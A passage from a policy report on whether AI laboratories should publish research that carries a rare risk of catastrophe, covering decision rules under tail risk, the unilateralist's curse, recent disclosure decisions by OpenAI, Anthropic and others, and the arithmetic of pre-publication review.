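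If very advanced AI is ten years away, slowing progress by 10% delays it by about 1.1 years. The guessed reduction in risk of 0.1 to 1 percentage points then works out to about 0.09 to 0.9 points per year of delay. Almost any value in that range passes the test above based on Ord's estimates, but only the top of the range passes the test that counts just the people alive today. People who accept the same guess about risk could therefore still disagree about publishing, because they care about different people.

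Suppose publishing a single paper brings advanced AI forward by three days, in line with Christiano's guess that his own work had sped it up by a few days. At the same rates, publication adds between 1 in 135,000 and 1 in 13,500 to the chance of extinction. If the paper is worth $1 billion and extinction would cost $8 quadrillion, the break-even probability is 1 in 8 million, so the expected harm far exceeds the benefit. But this result depends on the assumed three-day speedup. If rivals would have published the same method that week, or if the paper helps safety research enough to make up for the lost time, the added risk could be zero or negative.

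Christiano guessed that publishing what AI systems can do is beneficial on balance, but this guess did not cover new training methods. No newer published estimate seems to give separate figures for methods, code, weights and measurements, although the balance of benefit and harm probably differs between them.

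## How should one decide when the worst outcomes cannot be estimated?

An author who cannot estimate the chance of a disaster still has to decide whether to publish, and sensible decision rules can give opposite answers. Economists have debated this problem mostly in relation to climate change.

### Weitzman's argument

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well when extreme outcomes are so rare that leaving them out hardly changes the answer. Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some catastrophes these outcomes may matter more than everything else in the calculation.

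Suppose future income depends on something that follows a bell curve. If we know the curve's spread, extreme losses are too rare to matter much. But we have to estimate the spread from limited data, and data from ordinary years contain little information about extremes. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data gives a curve that looks like a bell in the middle but has a power-law tail. More data makes this tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

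Weitzman then accounted for people valuing an extra dollar more when they are poorer. At a commonly assumed level of risk aversion, someone whose income falls to a tenth of what it was values an extra dollar 100 times as much. In his model, this value rises exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the probability of the disaster falls only as a power of its scale. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and society should sacrifice almost anything to protect itself. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

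To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed a minimum level of consumption below which society dies. The minimum depends on λ, the value of survival as a multiple of yearly consumption. With his formulas and the same risk aversion, a society facing a probability q of extinction would give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of its consumption to remove the danger. If q is 0.5% and λ is 100, roughly the value people put on their own lives, the share is 33%. Weitzman thought λ should be much higher for a whole civilisation. Nobody knows its value, and the answer depends on it, rising to 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if it is 10,000.

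The argument assumes that losses have no known limit short of total ruin, that people remain risk-averse however poor they become, and that neither data nor theory can rule out extreme losses.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, questioned all of these assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined that we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Unless it sets a minimum level of consumption, Weitzman's model implies that we should pay even if the chance of a collision were far smaller than one in a trillion trillion. Societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be prohibitively expensive, so Nordhaus preferred to treat total ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

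He also showed that a heavy tail produces the infinity only if the tail is very heavy or people are very risk-averse. He examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, many caused by wars or swings in commodity prices, and found a tail too thin for the theorem to hold at normal levels of risk aversion. This is weak evidence about a global disaster, though, because each country had neighbours that could trade with it or send help. For the climate itself, he used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C.

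Nordhaus's most useful point for decisions about publication is that the theorem does not include policies. If an asteroid could destroy the world but nothing we do could stop it, that possibility should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defence.

Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He said he cared more about the basic idea than about the mathematics he had used to express it. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his climate models. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, those models also depend on an uncertain choice of function.

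Nordhaus makes a good case against the infinite result, but not against Weitzman's more modest claim that the answer can depend heavily on how the analyst treats the tail. Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether it does. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault because of the worst earthquake expected in a century. Planners can repeat the calculation for rarer and rarer earthquakes. They can ignore the rest of the tail if the safe distance soon stops changing, but not if it grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000. Nordhaus concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

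### From the climate to a research paper

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of dangers that might be comparable to climate change, although climate change worried him more. His reasons for worrying less about some dangers help to sort research papers. Astronomers have good records of asteroid orbits and past collisions. An artificial gene in a genetically modified crop is unlikely to take over in the wild, because natural selection has already acted on countless mutations. A paper on a new AI capability often has neither a long record nor a theory that limits the damage. But many papers can affect only a small part of life. A faster way to sharpen photographs does not put civilisation at risk, so its author can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

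Nordhaus's point about policy also applies to publishing research. If a rival is about to publish the same method anyway, the size of the possible disaster should barely affect the decision.

The comparison with climate change fails because withholding research can also end in catastrophe. Cutting emissions mostly costs money, although Weitzman asked how to weigh the dangers of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. If a laboratory keeps a result secret, defenders may miss a weakness that an attacker later finds, or the laboratory may gain power that nobody else can check. If both choices could lead to an infinite loss, the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. If both could lead to the same enormous but finite loss, the researcher should mainly ask which choice makes that loss less likely.

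### Four rules applied to one paper

Suppose a laboratory has found a cheap way for AI to detect flaws in the software that runs power grids. Grid operators could use the method to repair their systems, and attackers could use it to break in. Publishing it would bring $1 billion of ordinary benefits. A worldwide collapse of power grids would cost $100 trillion.

The team thinks publishing would add either 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a collapse, but cannot tell which. Not publishing would add 1 in 200,000, because operators would miss some flaws. The expected harm is either $10 million or $10 billion if the team publishes, and $500 million if it doesn't. All these figures are invented.

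To maximise expected value, the team must first decide how likely the higher risk figure is to be right. Publishing has an expected value about $490 million higher than silence if that probability is 10%, but about $510 million lower if it is 20%. The team has no evidence that could separate 10% from 20%, so its choice depends on a guess. However large the loss from a disaster, publishing is still better if the higher figure has less than about a 4.9% chance of being right, because silence risks the same disaster.

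Another approach is to take precautions against ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once will almost certainly be fine, but taking it 10,000 times brings a 63% chance of ruin, which would make any earlier gains worthless. Under a precautionary rule, the team compares the highest plausible risk of ruin for each option and chooses the option with the lower risk, whatever the other benefits. That risk is 1 in 10,000 if the team publishes the paper and 1 in 200,000 if it doesn't, so the team withholds it.

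This rule can make ruin more likely. If the higher figure has only a 1% chance of being right, silence is four to five times as likely as publication to cause a collapse, but a team following the rule still stays silent. A stricter rule against any risk of ruin would forbid both options. Weitzman asked whether his "generalized precautionary principle" would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and said he did not know the full answer.

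The team could instead ignore very small probabilities, for example by treating anything below 1 in 1,000 as zero. It would then count both risks of collapse as zero and publish to gain the $1 billion. This rule stops far-fetched disasters, like Nordhaus's asteroid, from controlling every decision. However, Quiggin (2018) points out in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that climate scientists call events with a probability of up to 5% "extremely unlikely", and that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are in that range.

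A lower threshold would avoid Quiggin's objection, but the result would still depend on how the team divides up its decisions. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the team publishes 100 papers that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk. It can ignore the risk of each paper, but the policy of publishing them all carries a risk of about 1%, which is ten times the threshold.

The last rule is that when the team might learn something useful, it should prefer a choice it can reverse. Withholding a paper is usually easier to reverse than publishing it, so the team holds the paper for a year and runs tests. But it may keep extending the delay, because there is always something more to learn, so it needs a way to tell when waiting is no longer worthwhile.

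### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) offers a way to think about this problem through the example of developing wild land. An owner who leaves land wild can still build on it later, but one who builds on it cannot restore it. If better information about the land's value will arrive in time, leaving it wild has an extra value, now known as quasi-option value. The OECD describes this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about the average outcome should count it.

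In the power-grid example, suppose the team gives the higher risk figure a 10% chance of being right, and a year of tests would show for certain which figure is right. Publishing now is worth $490 million more than never publishing. If the team waits for the tests, it will publish only if the lower figure is right. That has a 90% chance, and publishing would then be worth $1.49 billion, so waiting is worth $1.34 billion on average. This is $850 million more than publishing now, before subtracting the cost of waiting.

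The cost of waiting includes a year of lost benefits and the chance that attackers find a flaw that operators would have repaired. If that cost is $150 million, the team should wait. A less reliable test would be worth less, and a test that could not change the team's decision would be worth nothing.

A rival may also release the method during the year. If that happens and the higher figure is right, the team's tests will come too late to prevent the harm. A 50% chance of a rival release cuts the extra value of waiting to $425 million. If the chance is above about 82%, waiting is worth less than its $150 million cost, and the team should publish at once.

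*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This is often untrue of research. A laboratory can test a method privately, but it cannot observe what strangers would do with it. The laboratory might learn more by giving the method to a few grid operators than by withholding it for a year, and with less risk than publishing it.

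The effects of not publishing can't always be reversed either. While the team waits, operators may install equipment with flaws that the method would have found, and replacing it could take decades. Weitzman noticed a similar difficulty with the climate. Greenhouse gases are very hard to remove once they have built up, but money spent on clean technology is also hard to recover if the spending turns out to be unnecessary.

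### When any laboratory can release the result

If ten laboratories have the same result, the most optimistic one decides whether it becomes public. Suppose releasing it would do more harm than good, and each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one releases it. With twenty laboratories, that chance rises to 88%.

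*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and gave a formula for it. Let V be the true value of an action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N parties estimates V with a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. The chance that at least one party wrongly thinks the action is good is 1 − F(−V)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, this chance is 16% with one laboratory, about 50% with four and 58% with five.

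This can happen even if none of the laboratories is selfish or biased. Their average estimate may be accurate, but the highest estimate determines whether the result gets out, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. When release is good, having many laboratories helps, because one of them will almost certainly go ahead even if others are too cautious.

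Restraint can still be worthwhile despite the curse. If nine rivals each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful method, there is a 61% chance that at least one does. In the power-grid example, if they all decide during the year of tests, waiting is still worth about $330 million (39% of $850 million), more than twice its cost.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example from nuclear weapons. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy without proper scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether this was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, made a mistake when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to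 Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that when any one of several people could act alone for the common good, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest several ways to follow it.

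The laboratories could share their evidence and try to agree on whether to publish. They may be unable to do this if they don't know who else has the result, and telling the others about a dangerous result may itself spread the danger.

A laboratory can also correct its judgement without talking to anyone, by estimating what the result would be worth if every other laboratory were less optimistic and releasing it only if that value is still positive. In one version of the model, release is as likely to be good as bad, and the true values of results vary as much as laboratories' errors in estimating them. A laboratory should release a result only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two laboratories could act, and at least 1 when four could. Few people could do this calculation for a real paper, because they would need to know how many others have the result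 and the typical size of everyone's errors.

A simpler method is to keep one's own opinion but let someone else decide, or in their words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because the number of people would no longer matter. In the ten-laboratory example, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 65% to 10%. A majority vote would reduce it much further. A laboratory that cannot contact the others can imagine how they would vote.

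Requiring more laboratories to approve a release makes it more likely that they will block good results. The following figures assume that each of ten laboratories has a 10% chance of misjudging any result, good or harmful, and that their mistakes are independent. "Almost never" means less than once in a million.

| Approvals needed for release | Harmful result released | Good result blocked |
|---|---|---|
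| 1 | 65% | Almost never |
| 3 | 7% | Almost never |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 8 | Almost never | 7% |
| 10 | Almost never | 65% |

If all ten laboratories must approve a release, any one of them can block a good one by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to the veto of each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council. Under the principle of conformity, people should therefore also be less willing to block something alone. If a harmful release would be far worse than the loss of a good one, requiring eight approvals may be better than requiring six, but the laboratories would then lose 7% of their good results.

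Real laboratories' mistakes, like their discoveries, are not independent. Suppose that all ten laboratories misjudge a harmful result together in 5% of cases and err independently in the rest, with each laboratory's overall chance of error still 10%. The chance that at least one releases a harmful result falls from 65% to 45%, so the unilateralist's curse is weaker. But the chance that six or more approve it rises from 0.015% to 5%, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. Shared commercial interests would have a similar effect. The model assumes that everyone wants the common good, but companies that profit from release may all vote for it.

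The principle could also silence people with something important to say. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought nobody should leak them, so a vote among those people would have stopped him. An employee who wants to warn the public about a dangerous AI model could be in the same position.

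Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. Scholars in past centuries may also have been too deferential, and the curse would then have offset some of that deference. Scientists now win prizes for being first and original, so the curse may do more harm in science today than it used to.

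This is a plausible reason to apply the principle to new technical methods, which can earn their discoverers money and fame. The reason is much weaker for warnings, because employees who criticise their company may lose their jobs, which already discourages them from speaking out.

Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider vote, including people outside the government, might have supported Ellsberg. They also note that a vote restricted to those able to act could exclude people who never developed the means because they thought the action was a bad idea. Under such a rule, an AI laboratory that decided years ago not to build systems that attack computer networks would have no say in whether others should publish methods for building them, although it might have thought about the dangers more carefully than anyone.

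## What do AI laboratories publish and withhold now?

Each AI company decides for itself what to publish, and the leading American ones publish much less about how they build their models than they did in 2018. They often cite both safety and competition as reasons, which makes it hard to tell how much each one influenced the decision.

### How laboratories came to publish less

OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It promised to share more work on safety, policy and standards instead. The charter gave no commercial reason for the change. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no products to sell, and it set up a for-profit arm in March 2019.

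The first test of withholding a model was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI described in a paper on 14 February 2019. Because OpenAI feared misuse, including fake news, impersonation and spam, it initially released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November.

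OpenAI and its partners used those nine months to run studies. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 and the August version's 6.72, so moving to the full model added little credibility. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. If such a detector also classified about 95% of human writing correctly, and 1 article in 100 were machine-written, it would correctly flag 95 of 10,000 articles and wrongly flag 495, so 84% of the flagged articles would be human-written.

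By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay worked, or that the model was never very dangerous. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and the decision did bring far more press coverage than an ordinary paper would have. But OpenAI had no product to protect, so the safety reason is easier to believe here than in later cases.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that contained test results but left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for the omissions. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

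The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former staff who spoke to the newspaper mostly described a wish to stay ahead of competitors. A six-month delay can help a company keep its lead over rivals that are only a few months behind, but it does little to prevent misuse unless somebody uses the time to prepare a defence. One employee said the company had stopped a paper that showed its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

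### What they disclose now

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their training data, computing power, testing and the use of their models. Thirteen companies averaged 41 in the December 2025 edition, down from an average of 58 in the 2024 edition. Stricter questions and newly added companies explain some of the fall, but Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31.

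| Company | Score | What it disclosed about its methods by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Test results, risk reports and safety research, but no weights and little capability research |
| Google | 41 | Test results, many research papers and the weights of its smaller Gemma models |
| OpenAI | 35 | Test results and safety measures, and the weights of two smaller models |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Weights and detailed papers on training, but not the training data |
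| Meta | 31 | Weights of its Llama models, with a long paper on the methods behind Llama 3 but not Llama 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Weights of many of its Qwen models, with papers that describe the training in less detail |

IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can sell models and still disclose nearly everything the index covers. However, IBM does not compete to build the most capable models.

The index measures how much a company discloses, not how dangerous the disclosure is. Weights matter most for misuse, yet the three companies in the table that rely most on publishing weights have the lowest scores. A company's score therefore doesn't show how much risk it has taken or how careful it has been.

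Anthropic has the clearest policy on publishing capability research. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it said that it generally does not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. This policy applies the acceleration argument, but a company without that concern would also withhold such research to protect its methods.

Companies have mixed motives for openness too. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta could afford to give away its models because selling access to them was not its business. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in an interview the same year that secrecy would keep a company ahead only for a while, and that publishing helped attract talented people. DeepSeek went further than most in September 2025, when Nature published its peer-reviewed paper on R1. The company disclosed there that the reasoning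 stage of training had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. Zuckerberg had become more guarded by then, writing in July 2025 that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly.

### Do safety frameworks cover papers?

Most leading companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The non-profit METR has analysed twelve of these frameworks, as listed in its *Featured Research*. The twelve share several elements, including levels of capability that call for extra precautions, protection of the weights against theft, and safeguards on the use of a model. These elements all apply to models, and the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to require any review of research papers before publication.

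Before OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it trained a copy of the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a criminal might get out of it. OpenAI concluded that the copy stayed below the level its framework calls "High", and METR later published a summary of its own review of the method. The framework would not have required such a test for a paper that taught other people to train an equally strong model.

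Companies may review papers outside their safety frameworks, as Google DeepMind does. Outsiders can read the frameworks and hold companies to them, but the rules for papers are mostly internal.

### OpenAI's pretraining measurements

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published internal pretraining metrics. Leading laboratories usually treat such data as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

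The figures concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. OpenAI scores the model by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. This score is called log-perplexity, and a lower one means better predictions. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training.

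GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and 40%. A later model reached 0.76, or 47%, and then began to solve open problems in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his essay that he expected further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, or about 50%, but did not know what they would be.

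Pachocki's argument for publishing starts from that uncertainty. New abilities appear as the score falls, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones, so tests for known dangers may miss them. He also thought AI might discover many improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for safety research to keep up. He therefore wanted companies to agree on a score that none would go below until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring their models. Rivals cannot agree on such a limit if they don't know each other's scores. Pachocki accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this.

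Pachocki admitted several weaknesses in the measure. It leaves out gains made after pretraining, including those from teaching a model to reason step by step. The blogger thezvi noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit based on this score alone would have missed nearly all the progress in between. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind added that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki did not propose a figure or a date for the first limit.

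Microsoft responded with a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model for one of OpenAI's 2026 models. The scores are comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test code and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that other laboratories might need to report scores per byte of text instead. A model that scores 0.8 per token with four-byte tokens predicts as well as one that scores 1.0 with five-byte tokens, since both score 0.2 per byte. Microsoft competes with OpenAI but is also one of its largest investors, so its response is weak evidence of whether Google or Anthropic would do the same.

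Several people called on Anthropic to publish its scores. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, argued that such figures could not be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had released its own. That doesn't quite follow, because publishing them could help one company's reputation and hurt another's. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and thezvi suggested that securities law might make it risky to publish new figures before 14 December.

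OpenAI revealed how well its models predict code, but not how it had improved them. Competitors learn that a score of 0.76 is possible and that it may bring mathematical ability, which could justify spending more on pretraining. But without the test code, they can't tell exactly how far behind they are. Regulators and other laboratories can't check the scores without it either, which limits the safety benefit. This was probably a low-risk publication whose value depends on whether others publish similar scores.

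Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI may have had two other reasons: to stay in the news and to become the reference point that competitors must follow.

### The mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing the claimed solutions to open mathematics problems described earlier, but it kept the model that produced them private. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company was working to release the model responsibly and had given no date.

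Before releasing summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and not to use them as marketing. OpenAI followed part of this advice. It disclosed the average computing power per result and the number of problems attempted, but did not name the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

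The panel advised on how to release the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel described the batch as including solutions to hundreds of open questions but had not endorsed the findings. A computer had checked about 300 of the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew the three papers mentioned earlier because a sign error in one also affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

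The panel advised on credit, accuracy and presentation, not misuse. News reports do not mention a separate search for results that might help someone do harm, though OpenAI may have made one privately. Most of the manuscripts are surely harmless, but the release also included improvements to important algorithms, and code-breaking relies on the same kind of mathematics. Anthropic, by comparison, showed its lattice papers to outside cryptographers before publishing them.

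If just one of the release's 372 groups of related results were dangerous, a reviewer who read ten groups at random would miss it 97% of the time. Reviewers would have to check every group and understand both the mathematics and its possible uses. When AI can write hundreds of papers in one project, finding enough qualified reviewers becomes a problem.

Mathematicians who criticized the release mostly complained that checking the papers could take years, that some explanations made no sense, and that the release had wiped out the research plans of people early in their careers. These harms are common and moderate, unlike the rare and severe ones this report considers. The complaints show that a fast, open release can be unpopular even when nobody thinks it is dangerous.

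### The redacted study of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks on internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, but METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and to say whether the conclusions depended on it.

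In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It thought AI assistance probably caused most of the increase.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material includes a detailed list of the data METR saw and its analysis of what might slow progress down. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate. In a few cases, Anthropic had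 refused to show METR information it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a fuller answer from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that releasing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called the decision a trade-off.

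The safety reason for withholding the methods is plausible. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI do research twice as fast, describing them could help every competitor. METR's arrangement also let the public hear the main warning without disclosing the methods.

The redactions prevent outsiders from settling disagreements about the warning. The blog Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, reports that sceptics thought the study lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions. METR was confident that more computing power for training had not caused the speed-up, but the blog's author suggested that Anthropic may also have spent much more on running its models to write code and analyse experiments, in which case progress might slow when the money runs short. The unredacted report may well contain evidence on this, but readers cannot see it.

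Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 it said it had not reached the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR also believed that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Without the missing evidence, the public has to rely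 on a few people's judgement about whether Anthropic's extra precautions are due.

### How the companies weighed rare harm

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published an estimate of how likely its decision was to contribute to a catastrophe, or of how bad that would be, so outsiders can't put the companies' reasoning into the break-even formula. Pachocki wrote that one concern outweighed another, and McCandlish wrote that he thought the company had made the right call. Both considered severe harm and treated help to competitors as a drawback.

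OpenAI published how good its models had become, while Anthropic withheld what was making its models improve faster. A person could consistently support both decisions on the grounds that knowing the level of capability helps the public prepare, while knowing the causes of improvement mainly helps competitors. This defence does not cover all of Anthropic's redactions, since METR said they also limited how precisely it could report the acceleration itself.

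A company's motives are hardest to judge when the same decision serves both safety and profit. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about profit. If either kind of company would keep a valuable training method secret 95% of the time, she learns nothing about its motives from the secrecy. She learns more when the two motives conflict. If a safety-minded company would publish an unflattering test result 60% of the time and a profit-minded one only 20% of the time, publication raises the probability that the company is safety-minded from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning, the claim that Google DeepMind blocked a paper unflattering to Gemini is, if true, stronger evidence about its motives than its six-month embargo.

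METR's study is harder to interpret than it seems, because its finding that Anthropic was moving twice as fast alarmed safety researchers but could also attract investors. Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a similar problem with Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in October, listing it among the risks to the business. Even Tech Trenches believed there had been some delay, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties.

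A company that withheld a method only because publishing it might speed up competitors could publish it once they had caught up. By 2025 several companies had models better than GPT-4, but OpenAI had still not published GPT-4's size or training data. One possible reason is that some of the methods remained useful in newer models. Another is copyright, since authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI over the text it had used for training, and a full list of that text would have helped their lawyers.

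## Which disclosure rules fit rare but severe harm?

Reviewing papers before publication can make a harmful publication policy beneficial, but only if the reviewers are much better than chance at recognising severe cases.

### How good does review have to be?

In the 1,000-paper example, publishing everything gave a total of −511, because one disastrous paper worth −2,000 outweighed the other 999, which were worth +1,489 combined. If reviewers read every paper first, they might have a 50% chance of stopping the disastrous one but wrongly withhold 5% of the benefit of the others. The remaining benefit would be about 1,415 and the expected loss 1,000, so the expected total would rise to about +415.

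If reviewers stop the disastrous paper with probability c and lose a share w of the benefit, the expected total is 1,489 × (1 − w) − 2,000 × (1 − c).

| Benefit wrongly withheld (w) | c = 10% | c = 30% | c = 50% | c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −326 | +74 | +474 | +1,274 |
| 5% | −385 | +15 | +415 | +1,215 |
| 20% | −609 | −209 | +191 | +991 |

If reviewers lose 5% of the benefit, c must be about 29% to break even. Below that, publishing nothing would be better than publishing what they approve. If they lose 20% of the benefit, c must be about 40% to break even.

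Reviewers who can't recognise the disaster achieve very little. If they withhold 5% of papers at random, c and w are both 5%, and the total rises only from −511 to −485. If the total had been positive, withholding papers at random would have lowered it.

Reviewers may also judge powerful results to be more dangerous than minor ones. If they stopped the disaster half the time but always withheld the ten best papers, the total would be −11. Even good reviewers would mostly withhold harmless work. Losing 5% of the benefit means withholding about 50 typical papers, and on average only about 1 in 100 withheld papers would be the dangerous one.

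The worse the possible harm, the more accurate reviewers have to be. If the disaster were a hundred times worse and w stayed at 5%, reviewers would have to stop it more than 99% of the time for the total to be positive, and no panel is likely to be that reliable. A rule about topics could work better if the severe cases all come from one recognisable area. If 20 of the 1,000 papers are on one topic, and those 20 are the disaster and 19 ordinary papers, withholding them all gives a total of +1,470 without anyone having to judge which one is dangerous.

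### Can reviewers recognise a severe case?

Nobody can measure c directly in a field that has not had a disaster. The best-documented attempt to judge such a case is the dispute over the two bird flu papers. Experts quickly agreed that the papers needed attention but could not agree on how dangerous they were.

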